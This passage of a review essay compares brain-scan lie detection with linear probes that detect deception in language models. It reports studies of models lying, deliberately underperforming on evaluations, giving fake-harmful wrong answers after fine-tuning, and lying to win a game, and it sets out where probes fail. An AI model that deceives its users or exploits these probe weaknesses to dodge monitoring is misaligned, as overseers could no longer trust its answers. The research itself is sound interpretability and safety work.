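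Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect an intention to deceive rather than the content of a statement. Their claim about content is well supported, since the choice of facts hardly mattered. But the probes' sensitivity to wording doesn't show that they detect intention, because a probe that responded only to the instruction to lie would be just as sensitive.

They also tested whether different kinds of deception need different probes. They wrote one pair of instructions for each of 16 kinds, including white lies, bluffs, evasion and forgery. The pair for concealment, for example, contrasts being transparent about the basis of a claim with hiding how one knows it. They compared the probes with a baseline that used Goldowsky-Dill's instructions, on ten datasets of the model's own replies.

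The baseline probe had a mean AUC of 0.689. Its AUC was 0.984 on a game in which the model has to convince someone of a false fact, but only 0.374 on questions where the model is given a role that pressures it to deny something it knows. Replacing the baseline with the single probe that did best on a validation set raised the mean to 0.721. Choosing the best of the 16 specialized probes separately for each dataset raised the mean to 0.797 and the AUC on the pressure questions to 0.697.

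This last comparison is too favourable, because the researchers picked each winner by looking at the test results. When they picked a winner on half of a dataset, it came first again on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6.25% for a random pick. They also generated a new dataset for each kind of deception. The matching probe beat the baseline on 12 of the 16 datasets but ranked among the top three probes on only 8. Knowing what kind of deception to expect therefore helps somewhat, though the kinds overlap. For example, the scores of probes for evasion, exaggeration, forgery and white lies correlate strongly.

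One example from the pressure questions closely resembles the false alarm in the invented case. The prompt makes the model a Boeing spokesperson who should protect the company's reputation, and an airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about 737 MAX software problems before the crashes. The model answered truthfully, but the baseline probe flagged the answer as deceptive. The probe trained on an instruction to state the opposite of the truth classified it correctly. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the baseline probe may classify the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

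The baseline's AUC for detecting deliberate underperformance on evaluations was 0.518 on Gemma, although Goldowsky-Dill's group had reported at least 0.96 on all their test sets with the same kind of training data. Gemma 2 9B is a much smaller model and wrote its own replies, so this isn't a failed replication. It resembles the brain-scan result in which a method that had given 88% accuracy did poorly on scans from a different task. Gemma's activations contained the necessary information. When the researchers trained a probe on 80% of a dataset and tested it on the rest, the AUC was at least 0.993 for nine of the ten datasets. Such a probe may exploit quirks of its own dataset, but the result suggests that the baseline's main weakness is its training data, not its linear form.

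### Persona and knowledge

A probe might also respond to the role a model is playing or to the wording of its answer. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these from what the model knows. They used a dataset in which a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although earlier tests showed that it does. Most of the lies are statements such as "I do not know the answer." The same sentence is honest when the model cannot answer the question.

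They first trained an instruction-pair probe on the middle layer of Llama 3.3 70B. It ranked the lies above the honest answers with an AUC of 0.936, but at the threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat, it caught none of the 139 lies. AUC depends only on the order of the scores within the dataset. If the whole dataset scores lower than ordinary chat, even the highest-scoring lies can stay below the threshold. Zhang and colleagues found a milder form of this problem in AI agents. Their probe for falsified reports had an AUC of 0.979 but caught only 56.8% of cases at a 2% false alarm rate and 18.9% at 1%.

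Al Zami and colleagues then built two other detectors without using any labelled lies. Each is a direction, a list of weights obtained by subtracting one average activation from another. For the persona direction, they had the model play a range of deceptive and honest characters, then subtracted the honest average from the deceptive one. For the knowledge direction, they used 60 questions that the model could certainly answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about private details that no one had recorded. They prefilled every reply with the same denial of knowing the answer, which was false for the first 60 questions and true for the rest. They then subtracted the average for the unanswerable questions from the average for the answerable ones.

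The persona direction often responded to wording. A version built from characters that falsely deny knowledge flagged 88% of the model's lies about hazardous questions, but also 95% of its honest denials. To remove this cue, the researchers compared only denials with the same wording and scored the same replies with 1,000 random directions. The table shows AUCs for these comparisons. The last column gives the AUC that only 2.5% of random directions exceed.

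| Model | Best main persona direction | Knowledge direction | Upper limit for random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.721 | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.784 | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.550 | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.624 | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The knowledge direction exceeds the random limit clearly on Mistral, by less on Llama and narrowly on Qwen. It does not exceed it on Gemma, although that test had only 34 lies. Random directions can reach an AUC above 0.7, which suggests a problem with the comparison. The lies and the honest denials use the same words but answer different questions, so a detector can still separate them by topic.

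The instruction-pair probe did about as well as the knowledge direction on Llama's identical denials, with an AUC of 0.779. It must therefore respond to something beyond the words of the reply, which could be knowledge or the topic of the question. Adding the persona and knowledge scores improved results on only some models and datasets. When the researchers allowed a false alarm rate of 1% on each dataset's honest answers, none of the six detectors caught half of the lies on any model.

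### Instructions to volunteers and to models

When researchers instruct volunteers or models to lie, the instruction labels the data but also introduces another difference between the lies and the true answers, which a classifier may learn instead. The volunteer with two playing cards has to remember which one to deny, and in one experiment he also pressed a different button for it. The model has the word "dishonest", or a similar word, in its prompt.

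A volunteer told to lie gives a false answer, whereas the standard training pairs for probes contain only true ones. The missing cases, such as an honest answer after an instruction to lie, are much easier to supply for a model, because a researcher can prefill the answer and record the activations. A volunteer who answers honestly after that instruction spoils the trial. The nearest equivalent in people is the inverse condition, and the bracket test similarly separates obedience from truth in models.

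Accuracy figures from the two fields also measure different kinds of generalization. Davatzikos's group tested their classifier on a new person doing the same task. Goldowsky-Dill's group tested their probe in new scenarios but on the same model, since a probe works only on the model it was trained on. Comparing the classifier's accuracy with the probe's AUC therefore can't show which detector is better. For models, the harder test is whether training on instructed deception carries over to deception that nobody requested, and it seems to do so only partly. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) found that a probe trained on instructed deception detected unrequested deception with an AUC of 0.918, compared with 0.981 for a probe trained on unrequested deception.

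## Brain-scan studies of more lifelike and freely chosen lies

Researchers have tried to make laboratory lies more realistic in two ways. Some stage a crime and then tell volunteers what to deny, so the deed is lifelike but the lie is still instructed. Others let volunteers decide whether to lie, usually for money. These lies are unprompted, but the researchers may not know which answers were false.

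### Staged crimes

Farah and colleagues call the ring-or-watch theft in Kozel's early experiments a small step towards realism. Kozel, Johnson and colleagues (2009) went further in *Functional MRI Detection of Deception After Committing a Mock Sabotage Crime*. They recruited adults from the community and randomly divided them into two groups. The mock-crime group damaged and stole compact discs containing incriminating video footage, and picked up an envelope from a researcher. The no-crime group did neither. Both groups were later instructed to say in the scanner that they had picked up an envelope but had not sabotaged any video evidence.

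Everyone therefore told one lie, the saboteurs about the discs and the innocent people about the envelope. This design is demanding because a method that detected that someone was lying, but not what the lie was about, could not tell the groups apart.

The method identified the lie in the ring-or-watch test for 25 of 36 people, and the researchers looked at the sabotage results only for those 25. The computer classified 24 of them. It identified all 9 saboteurs, a sensitivity (hit rate) of 100%, but cleared only 5 of the 15 innocent people, a specificity of 33%.

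The perfect hit rate is weak evidence that the method works, because the method labelled 19 of the 24 people guilty, and any method that labels nearly everyone guilty will catch nearly all the guilty. If five of the 24 had been cleared at random, all five would have been innocent about 7% of the time. The groups were also small, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, from 66% to 100% for the hit rate and from 12% to 62% for specificity. Leaving out the eleven people on whom the method had not worked in the simpler test probably also made the results look better. At best, such a test could help to clear suspects, but the only evidence for that so far is the five people it correctly cleared.

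For *Detection of deception based on fMRI activation patterns*, Cui, Vanman and colleagues (2013) staged a murder and gave participants a modified concealed information test. They scanned people both when they answered deceptively and when they learned whether the deception had succeeded. During the answers, activity in the right lower outer prefrontal cortex correctly identified 81.25% of both the "murderers" and the innocents. When the deception succeeded, activity in the right inferior parietal lobule correctly identified 93.75% of the "murderers" and 87.5% of the innocents.

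Cui and colleagues suggest that the response to a successful lie may be a more valid sign of deception than the response while telling it. The idea has some appeal because only a deceiver can react to having fooled someone, whereas an innocent witness may recognise a murder weapon. However, an honest suspect might also be relieved when the examiner believes him. The gain in accuracy is also small. All the percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, so if each group had 16 people, the gain amounts to correctly classifying two more murderers and one more innocent person. The regions used were also among those that stood out in the same experiment, and choosing regions this way can inflate accuracy.

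A staged crime gives the guilty participants vivid memories as well as something to lie about. *Evidence of memory from brain data*, a review, describes a 2015 experiment that compared three ways of acquiring such memories. One group planned a realistic theft of money and a CD but did not carry it out, a second planned and committed the theft, and a third, the "informed innocents", learned half of the relevant details in a neutral context. A classifier could reliably determine whether a person knew the details, but it could not identify the person's group significantly better than chance.

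*Memory detection using fMRI* reports slightly more encouraging results from an experiment with these groups. It found some differences between the brain activity patterns of the thieves and the informed innocents, but it also warns that innocent people who know details of the crime have a high risk of failing the test. Making the crime more realistic therefore does not solve the problem that a scan may detect knowledge rather than lying.

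### Cheating on coin flips

To study real dishonesty, researchers have to give people a reason and a chance to lie. In *Patterns of neural activity associated with honest and dishonest moral decisions*, Greene and Paxton (2009) paid people for correctly predicting computerized coin flips and deducted money for wrong predictions. In some trials, participants recorded each prediction before the flip, so they could not cheat. In others, they made the prediction privately and afterwards reported whether it had been right.

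Greene and Paxton used a cover story to explain why the experiment made cheating so easy. They told participants that the study was about paranormal abilities, and that people might predict the future better when their predictions were private and money was at stake. When some participants pointed out that they could cheat, the experimenter replied that this was an unavoidable by-product of the design and encouraged them to follow the directions, so anyone who lied was breaking the rules.

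Greene and Paxton could not see the private predictions, so they inferred dishonesty from the number of wins each person reported. Fourteen of the 35 people claimed to be right at least 69% of the time, which would happen by luck less than once in a thousand cases. This dishonest group averaged 84%. The 14 people with the lowest figures, who averaged 52%, formed the honest group, and the other seven were ambiguous.

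This method can identify people who cheated, but not which of their answers were lies. Each participant made 70 private predictions for stakes of $3 to $7. Someone who reported winning 84% of the time claimed about 59 wins. Luck would produce about 35, so about 24 of the reported wins, or 40%, were lies, and only the participant knew which ones.

Greene and Paxton therefore compared trials with and without the opportunity to cheat. When the dishonest group reported wins that they could have made up, the signal in the upper outer prefrontal cortex was stronger than during wins that they could not have faked. This agrees with the studies of instructed lies. Unexpectedly, the signal was also stronger when the same people admitted losses that they could have hidden than during unavoidable losses. This difference was clearer than the one for wins and covered more regions, including the anterior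 cingulate cortex, the upper and lower outer prefrontal cortex and the right parietal lobe. Researchers associate most of these regions with self-control, and many studies of instructed lies had linked them to lying.

Reaction times showed the same pattern. The dishonest group took 800 milliseconds to admit a loss they could have hidden and 611 to report an unavoidable one. For wins, the times were nearly equal (527 and 504 milliseconds). The honest group took no longer to admit an avoidable loss (556 milliseconds) than an unavoidable one (580), and the scans showed no extra activity. All 14 honest people later said they had known they could cheat. Greene and Paxton concluded that these people were honest because they weren't tempted, rather than because they resisted temptation.

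The theory that a liar has to suppress the truth cannot explain strong activity during a truthful admission. The cheats may have been resisting temptation, or the activity may come from deciding whether to lie, whatever the decision. Greene and Paxton consider the second explanation perhaps the simplest. It could also explain why the effect was weaker for wins, since every avoidable loss involved a decision not to lie, while most of the reported wins were genuine and required no such decision. Greene and Paxton found no difference in the control regions between the dishonest group's reported wins and its admitted losses. The genuine wins mixed in with the lies could have hidden a real difference, but the result does not support the idea that activity in these regions separates a cheat's lies from the same person's truths.

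The scans did contain some information about how often people cheated. A statistical model based on activity in five brain regions accounted for 79% of the variation in reported wins among the 35 people. But the researchers built the model by starting with 20 measurements and discarding the less useful ones, which makes a close fit likely in so small a group, and they did not test it on anyone else. They suggest that interrogators who want to know whether a suspect is trustworthy, rather than whether a particular statement is true, might learn more by making the suspect unsure whether to lie.

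Later work suggests that the role of the brain's control regions depends on the person. Abe (2020), in *Overriding a moral default for honesty or dishonesty*, says that some studies support the view that honesty takes willpower, and others the view that it is effortless. Speer, Smidts and Boksem (2021), in *Different Neural Mechanisms Underlie Non-habitual Honesty and Non-habitual Cheating*, describe an earlier experiment of theirs that may reconcile the two views. In that experiment, activity in control regions, particularly the inferior frontal gyrus, helped people who usually cheated to be honest and people who were usually honest to cheat.

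A lie detector that treated this activity as a sign of lying would therefore be right about a habitually honest person and wrong about a habitual cheat. The paper's title states that different neural mechanisms underlie an honest person's occasional cheating and a cheat's occasional honesty, so a classifier that uses finer patterns might still tell them apart. But it would have to do so without the examiner knowing how the person usually behaves.

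### Lies for money and the motives behind them

In other experiments, people choose between true and false messages, so the researchers know which ones are lies. The usual design is a sender game, in which one player (the sender) has information that another (the receiver) needs, and can earn more by misleading the receiver. In *Contribution of self- and other-regarding motives to (dis)honesty*, participants sent the deceptive message in 45% of trials on average, with individual rates ranging from 17% to 90%. This variation makes it harder to train a classifier, because some people supply few lies and others few truths.

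The motives behind freely chosen lies also show up in brain scans. Sun, Lee and colleagues (2016), in *Unfolding the Spatial and Temporal Neural Processing of Making Dishonest Choices*, scanned 25 people during an economic exchange game. Dishonest choices produced a stronger signal in the anterior insula and in the striatum, a deep structure that also responds to rewards. Kim and Kim (2021), in *Neural Representation in mPFC Reveals Hidden Selfish Motivation in White Lies*, studied lies that benefit both the liar and the other person. They estimated how selfish a person's motives were by how closely activity in the medial prefrontal cortex during these lies resembled activity there during purely selfish ones. If brain activity reflects why people lie, a classifier trained on profitable lies may learn to detect the wish for profit.

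*Distinguishing deception from its confounds* (Lee, Niu and colleagues, 2024) tested this possibility with two matched games. In the deception game, the sender saw two ways of dividing money with a receiver. Option A might give the sender $10 and the receiver $7, and option B the reverse. The receiver had to choose an option without seeing the amounts. The sender could either lie that A would earn the receiver more or truthfully say that B would.

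The control game had the same players, choices and payoffs, but the sender told the receiver only "I prefer that you choose option A" or "I prefer that you choose option B". Lee and colleagues treat these messages as neither true nor false. A sender who recommended A acted selfishly in both games but lied only in the first.

The researchers told the senders that receivers follow the suggestion 78% of the time, and gave no feedback on what the receivers did. To determine the bonus, they later drew one trial from each game at random and carried out the sender's suggestion with 78% probability. They excluded 7 of the 40 people for making the same choice on nearly every trial of at least one game, which left 33 for the analysis.

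People recommended the selfish option in 61.9% of trials in the control game, but in only 54.6% of trials where doing so required a lie. Those who lied most were also not necessarily those who chose most selfishly in the control game. The need to lie therefore mattered to at least some of them, so a detector might be able to pick up more than selfishness.

### What the classifier detected

Lee and colleagues trained a classifier on whole-brain scans from the deception game, leaving out one person at a time for testing. In one version, they used one averaged lie image and one averaged truth image per person, as Davatzikos's group had done with instructed lies. The classifier told the two images apart for 26 of 33 people (78.8%). That is lower than the 88.6% in the earlier study, though the tasks and classifiers differed.

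In the second version, the classifier scored every trial separately, and its AUC was only 0.566. Averaging can explain most of the difference between the two results, because a single brain image is very noisy and each person played 40 trials. If the noise follows a bell curve and varies independently from trial to trial, averaging 20 lies and 20 truths would turn an AUC of 0.566 into an accuracy of about 77%, close to what the researchers found. But they could average this way only because they knew which messages were lies. An examiner does not know this about a suspect's answers, and would have to ask the same question, or very similar ones, many times to get the same benefit.

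Lee and colleagues then ran the unchanged classifier on scans from the control game, in which nobody lied. It gave higher scores to selfish messages than to generous ones, whereas a detector that responded only to deception should have performed at chance. With selfish messages counted as "lies", its accuracy was 69.7% per person (23 of 33) and its AUC was 0.554 per trial. Neither figure differed significantly from the corresponding one for real lies.

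With only 33 people, the study could have missed a moderate advantage for real lies, so it does not prove that the classifier was equally good at both tasks. But the classifier detected selfishness better than chance, so much of its success with lies must have come from something the two games had in common. This might be the pursuit of gain, thinking about what the receiver will believe, or arousal from breaking a social norm. When the researchers mixed lies from the first game with selfish messages from the second, the classifier could not tell them apart better than chance.

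Lee and colleagues compare this to a pregnancy test, which measures a hormone rather than pregnancy itself. The test works well in the general population because few people who aren't pregnant have high levels of the hormone. It does poorly in a group that includes patients with certain cancers that also raise those levels. A lie detector with poor discriminant validity can likewise have high accuracy until it is tested on people who set it off without lying. In an interrogation, these would include honest suspects acting in their own interest.

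### Removing the selfish signal

The classifier might still have been using some signal of deception along with the signal of selfishness. To find out, Lee and colleagues developed a method called dual-goal tuning, which tunes the classifier to detect lies in the deception game as well as possible while performing at chance in the control game.

Like a linear probe, the classifier has a list of weights, *w*, with one number for each voxel. The researchers compute a second list, *c*, from the control game. It records how strongly the signal in each voxel rises or falls with selfish choices. If *c*·*w* is positive, selfish messages tend to get higher scores than generous ones. They correct the weights by subtracting a multiple of *c*:

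new *w* = *w* − λ × (*c*·*w* / *c*·*c*) × *c*

With λ = 1, the product of *c* and the new weights is zero. Suppose a brain has two voxels with weights (3, 1), and selfish messages in the control game raise both voxels by 1, so *c* = (1, 1). Then *c*·*w* is 4 and *c*·*c* is 2, so the correction subtracts (4/2) × (1, 1) and leaves weights of (1, −1). A selfish but honest message now adds 1 − 1 = 0 to the score instead of 3 + 1 = 4. If a lie raises the first voxel by 3 and the second by 1, it now adds 3 − 1 = 2 instead of 9 + 1 = 10. The remaining 2 is the part that selfishness cannot explain.

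The list *c* varies from person to person, so a correction that works perfectly on the training data may be too strong or too weak for someone new. Lee and colleagues therefore adjusted λ so that the classifier would perform at chance on the control scans of people left out of the training.

| Measure, for single trials | Original classifier | After dual-goal tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Lies against truths (AUC) | 0.566 | 0.560 |
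| Correlation of the score with selfish choices in the control game | 0.084 | −0.007 |
| Lies against selfish but honest messages (AUC) | Not above chance | 0.533 |

The correlation with selfishness disappeared, and the classifier told lies from truths almost as well as before. It also distinguished lies from selfish messages better than chance. This is stronger evidence than the missing correlation, because a small study can easily miss a correlation that exists. However, an AUC of 0.533 is very close to guessing. The result supports the claim that the scans contain some signal related to deception, but the classifier would be almost useless for judging a single answer.

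Simpler remedies worked less well. Deleting the voxels that responded to selfish choices lowered accuracy, because many of them also carried information about lying. Another remedy was to add the control trials to the training data, all labeled "truth", which resembles the advice to train a deception probe on the missing cases. This was not enough in Lee and colleagues' data, because the classifier could learn a stricter threshold for calling something a lie and still give selfish truths higher scores than generous ones.

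Lee and colleagues also trained separate classifiers on small spheres of 33 voxels throughout the brain to see where the signal came from. Of the places that predicted lying, 18% also predicted selfish choices under a strict statistical criterion, and 88% did under the loosest one. The left occipital pole, a visual area at the back of the brain, had predicted lies well, but lost all its predictive power after dual-goal tuning. The superior frontal gyrus and the upper part of the anterior cingulate cortex kept some of theirs. Langleben's first card experiment had found stronger activity in the same two areas.

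These regions are not necessarily specific to lying. Only the deception game contained messages that could be true or false, so the remaining signal may come from working out whether a message is true. Lee and colleagues also mention inhibition, working memory and concern about the impression one makes as other possible sources. A control game removes only the processes that it shares with the deception game. To exclude memory or effort, researchers would need other control tasks, with their own corrections.

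### Which kind of realism changes the brain map

Staged crimes, coin flips and sender games are realistic in different ways. A 2021 meta-analysis, which Lee and colleagues cite, sorted fMRI deception tasks by three aspects of ecological validity: whether participants themselves intend to lie, whether they interact with another person, and whether they have a motive. The tasks most often lacked intention, followed by social interaction. When researchers supplied a motive, it was usually money.

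The meta-analysis pooled 59 comparisons of brain activity. Lying under instruction involved the left angular gyrus, in the parietal lobe, and the right inferior frontal gyrus. Tasks in which people intended to lie involved a different region, the upper part of the left lateral occipital cortex. The right inferior frontal gyrus also seemed to be involved in the social side of lying, whether the interaction was real or simulated. Paying people had no detectable effect on the pattern of brain activity.

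Tasks that scored high on ecological validity activated only the right insula and the anterior cingulate cortex on both sides, fewer regions than the other tasks. The meta-analysis suggests that more natural lies may require less of the brain's specialized machinery. The difference could also arise because few tasks let people form their own intention to lie, and pooling fewer studies reveals fewer regions even when the underlying activity is the same. The link between intention and an occipital region also calls for caution, because in Lee and colleagues' experiment the signal in a neighbouring visual area was not specific to lying.

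If these differences are real, they create a problem for classifiers trained on instructed lies. Instructed lies produce some of their most consistent activity in the lower outer prefrontal cortex, which includes the right inferior frontal gyrus. A classifier that relied on this gyrus, for example, could miss a lie that someone chose to tell, or respond to the social situation rather than the lie. The pooled maps describe average activity in groups, so they cannot show how much accuracy would fall. Measuring that would require training a classifier on instructed lies and testing it on freely chosen ones, preferably from the same people.

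### Small gains and no punishment

Freely chosen laboratory lies still carry lower stakes than the lies that matter in court. In the example from Lee and colleagues' game, a successful lie gains the sender $3 and costs the receiver $3. Greene and Paxton paid at most $75 in winnings, on top of a $75 participation fee. The meta-analysis found that money made no difference, but it pooled laboratory tasks, so it provides little evidence about lies told when someone's freedom is at stake.

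These experiments lack the danger of real deception as well as the reward. A sender who chooses the false message is picking one of two options the experimenter gave her, and nobody will punish her for it. Participants in the coin-flip study broke the rules when they cheated, but they had reason to think that no one could prove it. Kozel's saboteurs did something resembling a crime, but a researcher had told them to do it and to deny it. If fear of prison changes the signal in guilty and innocent suspects alike, a threshold set using relaxed students could produce misses, false alarms or both.

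Participants in laboratory studies also have little to invent. Lee and colleagues point out that even when participants choose whether to lie, experimenters still decide how they can do it. When participants lie by pressing a button to send a ready-made falsehood, they don't have to make up a story, rehearse it or answer follow-up questions. Greene and Paxton warn that prepared lies might look different in the scanner. Researchers could let participants make up their own stories or pay them more, but they cannot threaten volunteers with prison, and in real criminal cases they seldom know for certain who is lying.

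## Probes tested on lies the model was not told to tell

Researchers can easily get both instructed and uninstructed lies from the same language model, which is hard to do with a volunteer in a scanner. They can tell the model to deceive in one set of prompts and give it only a motive to deceive in another, then train a probe on either set and test it on the other.

Luikham tested probes on uninstructed lies with Llama 3.1 70B. Every prompt gave the model a role, stated a fact and asked about it. In the instructed set, the prompt also told the model to answer honestly, to deceive by fabrication (stating something false) or to deceive by omission (leaving out something relevant). In one case, the model played the operator of a fleet of autonomous delivery vehicles, and a user asked whether a vehicle had completed a delivery by itself when it had needed remote help.

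In the other set, the prompt gave the model a motive to lie but did not tell it to. In one example, the model compiled safety logs for a factory where a guard failure had injured a worker. Reporting this would bring heavy fines and a stop-work order. A user then asked whether a guard failure had caused an injury.

Luikham labelled replies in the instructed set by the instruction the model had received, while in the other set a second language model judged whether each reply was deceptive. A human who rated 120 replies agreed with the judge on 85% of them for fabrication and 82% for omission. Another language model wrote the scenarios, and nobody has confirmed that they are realistic. A reply can deceive by omission without containing a false statement, so some of the deceptive replies are not lies in the strict sense.

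### Training on one kind and testing on the other

The table shows the best results for each combination. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of deceptive replies that the probe flags and the share of honest replies that it does not flag. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Trained on | Tested on | Balanced accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Instructed | Unprompted | 0.893 | 0.918 |
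| Unprompted | Unprompted | 0.934 | 0.981 |
| Unprompted | Instructed | 0.980 | 0.999 |

Averaged over three runs, the probe trained on instructed deception missed 18% of the unprompted deceptive replies, compared with 9% for the probe trained on unprompted deception. Each probe wrongly flagged about 4% of the honest replies. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 134 deceptive and 134 honest replies.

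The figure of 0.893 shows how well a probe trained on instructed lies can do when unprompted lies are available to tune it. Luikham trained this probe on the last token of the prompt, after the instruction to deceive, and applied it to the tokens of the unprompted replies. In one of the runs, probes trained and applied this way had a balanced accuracy of 0.500 at layers 20 and 25, 0.638 at layer 30 and 0.873 at layer 35. A researcher with only instructed lies would have had trouble choosing the tokens and layer, because tests on instructed deception may not reveal such differences. For example, another set of probes, trained on the tokens of instructed replies, classified instructed replies perfectly at all five layers that Luikham reports.

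The probes from layers 20 and 25 may still have been somewhat useful, because a badly placed threshold can also produce a balanced accuracy of 0.5. But correcting the threshold would again require examples of unprompted lies.

Probes trained on unprompted lies transferred almost perfectly to instructed lies. Luikham suggests two possible reasons. Unprompted deception may leave subtler traces, so the probe has to learn something more general, or its noisier labels may have kept the probe from relying on quirks of one setting. The invented probe with two features suggests a third possible reason. A probe trained on unprompted lies could never use the instruction as a shortcut, so adding an instruction removes nothing it relies on.

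Classifiers transferred much worse when they had to identify the type of deception. Luikham trained classifiers to label each reply as fabrication, omission or honest. The one trained on instructed replies correctly labelled 99.5% of the honest replies in the unprompted set, but only 16% of the fabrications and 39% of the omissions. Random guessing would give 33%. The classifier trained on unprompted replies correctly labelled at least 92% of each type in the instructed set.

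### What a cosine of 0.5 means

Luikham also compared the two kinds of deception geometrically, using for each the direction from the average honest reply to the average deceptive one. The cosine measures how closely two directions *u* and *v* agree:

cos = (*u*·*v*) / (|*u*| × |*v*|)

where |*u*| is the length of *u*. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. At layer 35, the cosine between the instructed and unprompted directions was 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission.

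A cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. Suppose a model had only two activations, and instructed deception shifted them along (1, 0) while unprompted deception shifted them along (0.5, 0.87). A probe that had learned the direction (1, 0) would measure only the first activation, so an unprompted lie would change the probe's score half as much as an instructed lie that shifted the activations equally far.

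At a cosine of 0.5, a probe picks up half the change between honest and deceptive replies, which can still be enough for fairly good detection. If the scores of the two kinds of reply follow bell curves with centres four standard deviations apart, a threshold halfway between them classifies 97.7% of replies correctly. With centres two standard deviations apart, the figure is 84.1%, provided someone moves the threshold to the new midpoint.

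It is also far above chance. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, and their cosine typically has a size of 1/√*d*, where *d* is the number of activations. Llama 3.1 70B has 8,192 activations per token, which gives 0.011 and matches the chance level Luikham reports.

The cosine doesn't tell us what the two directions have in common. Every prompt in both sets stated the true fact, and the deceptive replies contradicted it or left it out. Both directions could therefore reflect a mismatch between the prompt and the reply, even if the model represented the intention to mislead quite differently in the two sets.

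Luikham tested whether the directions influence behaviour by adding them to the activations while the model was writing, a technique called steering. On prompts that supplied only a motive, adding the instructed direction raised the judge's average fabrication score from 6 to 85 out of 100. Subtracting it made 97% of the fabricated replies honest by the judge's standard, compared with an average of 35% for random directions. Judging by the percentages, there seem to have been only 29 such replies.

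The directions that steered the model best came from the last token of the prompt. At that token, the instructed and unprompted directions were nearly orthogonal (cosines of 0.052 and 0.008), and a probe trained on the unprompted set could barely predict whether the model would deceive (AUC 0.604). A direction that can make a model lie is therefore not necessarily good for detecting its lies. Adding the instructed direction may have much the same effect as adding the instruction.

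### Lies trained into a model

Fine-tuning can also make a model lie when the prompt doesn't tell it to. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) studied models that respond to harmful requests with answers that sound dangerous but are deliberately wrong. Like Goldowsky-Dill's group, the researchers trained probes on true facts that followed honest or dishonest instructions. They then asked whether the probes detected deception or only the instruction to deceive.

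Checking whether a weapon recipe would work takes an expert, so the researchers used school maths problems rewritten to involve crimes, such as smuggling contraband through an airport. They kept a problem only if a model had solved a harmless version of it, such as one about packing for a sailing expedition. If the model then got the criminal version wrong, the error was probably deliberate.

The reasoning model QwQ-32B, given a system prompt to deceive on harmful questions, gave 85 right and 85 wrong answers. The probe separated them with an AUC of 0.958, though the researchers chose its layer using the same problems. They then removed the system prompt and fine-tuned the model on about 900 correct solutions to ordinary problems and about 100 wrong solutions to criminal ones. The fine-tuned model deceived on some criminal problems and treated others as ordinary maths, and the probe still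 separated the two groups.

The probe must therefore respond to more than an instruction in the prompt. But the solutions used for fine-tuning included written reasoning in which the model decides to give a wrong answer. The original reasoning had often cited the system prompt, so the researchers had another language model rewrite it to present the wrong answer as the model's own choice. The probe's score averages over the reasoning as well as the answer, so the probe may have detected a plan that was stated in the text. In the earlier test with the system prompt, GPT-5 read QwQ's reasoning and agreed with the probe on every problem.

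The same fine-tuning gave a different result with Qwen3-32B. In one smuggling problem, the model wrote that it would introduce an error and worked out a false total of 20 pounds, then gave the correct answer of 16. The probe gave high deception scores to such replies and no longer separated right answers from wrong ones. Panfilov and colleagues treat this as a failure that occurs when a model's reasoning does not match its answer. The high scores for correct answers are false alarms if the label describes what the model told the user, but arguably correct if it describes what the model planned.

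### Lies told to win a game

Games can give a model a reason to lie without an explicit order. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) adapted the party game Secret Hitler, in which players belong to hidden factions. They gave each model a made-up transcript in which it secretly led one faction and the other players demanded to know its allegiance. Telling the truth would probably lose it the game. A law in the game forbade lying, but nobody enforced it. All 38 models lied at least once, although some had only two trials.

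The researchers studied these lies with sparse autoencoders instead of training a probe on them. Sparse autoencoders are networks that re-express a model's activations as a large set of features, of which only a few are active at a time. Another language model had labelled each feature. In Google's Gemma, features labelled "deception and betrayal" or "falsehoods in political speech" were inactive during most of the lies. Only one of the expected features, for secrecy in interactions, was reliably active. In Llama 3.3 70B, turning deception-related features up or down did not stop the lying, although turning down features for bananas stopped the model from mentioning bananas.

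These results are stronger evidence against relying on feature labels than against using probes. A feature labelled "deception and betrayal" may respond to text about deception, such as the plot of a novel, rather than to the model's own lies. A probe trained on examples of lying does not depend on such labels.

DeLeeuw and colleagues also looked at all the features together, without labels, while Llama models responded to 149 versions of a scenario offering an insider tip. Replies in which the model made the trade clustered separately from those in which it refused. This compares trading with refusing rather than lies with truths. The features that differed most concerned securities regulation, financial transactions, trade-execution code and quantity fields, as one would expect when the model places an order in only one group. The researchers call their findings preliminary.

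Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, proposes a method that needs no labelled lies. It is based on the idea that a model that lies about something it knows has conflicting information in its activations, which makes them harder to summarize. At each layer, the activations form a table with one row per token. A technique called singular value decomposition breaks this table into simple patterns and assigns each a strength, its singular value. Nyoma measures the share of strength outside the eight strongest patterns:

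residual rank = 1 − (sum of the 8 largest singular values) / (sum of all singular values)

If three patterns had strengths 6, 3 and 1, and the formula subtracted only the strongest, the result would be 1 − 6/10 = 0.4. Nyoma averages the residual rank over all layers for two replies to the same question, one honest and one deceptive, and picks the reply with the higher average as the lie.

To separate lying from being wrong, Nyoma trained a small GPT-2 model to answer wrongly when the prompt contained a trigger word and correctly otherwise. A second copy learned only the wrong answers. The residual rank was 0.165 for the triggered answers and 0.077 for the same answers from the second copy. This comparison helps control for error, but the trigger is a confounder because only the first model's deceptive prompts contained it. Extra tokens tend to raise the residual rank, which is always 0 for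 a table with eight rows or fewer because such a table has at most eight singular values. Even one added word could therefore make a difference in a short question. Nyoma matched the prompt lengths in a later test with instructed role-play, and all 20 lies still had the higher residual rank.

In a bluffing game, Nyoma told two models that they had to make the user believe something false to win, but let them invent the false answer. The 35 questions yielded 24 usable lies from Qwen2.5-7B and 11 from Phi-3-mini. Every lie had a higher residual rank than the truthful answer the same model gave to the same question when prompted to help a teammate.

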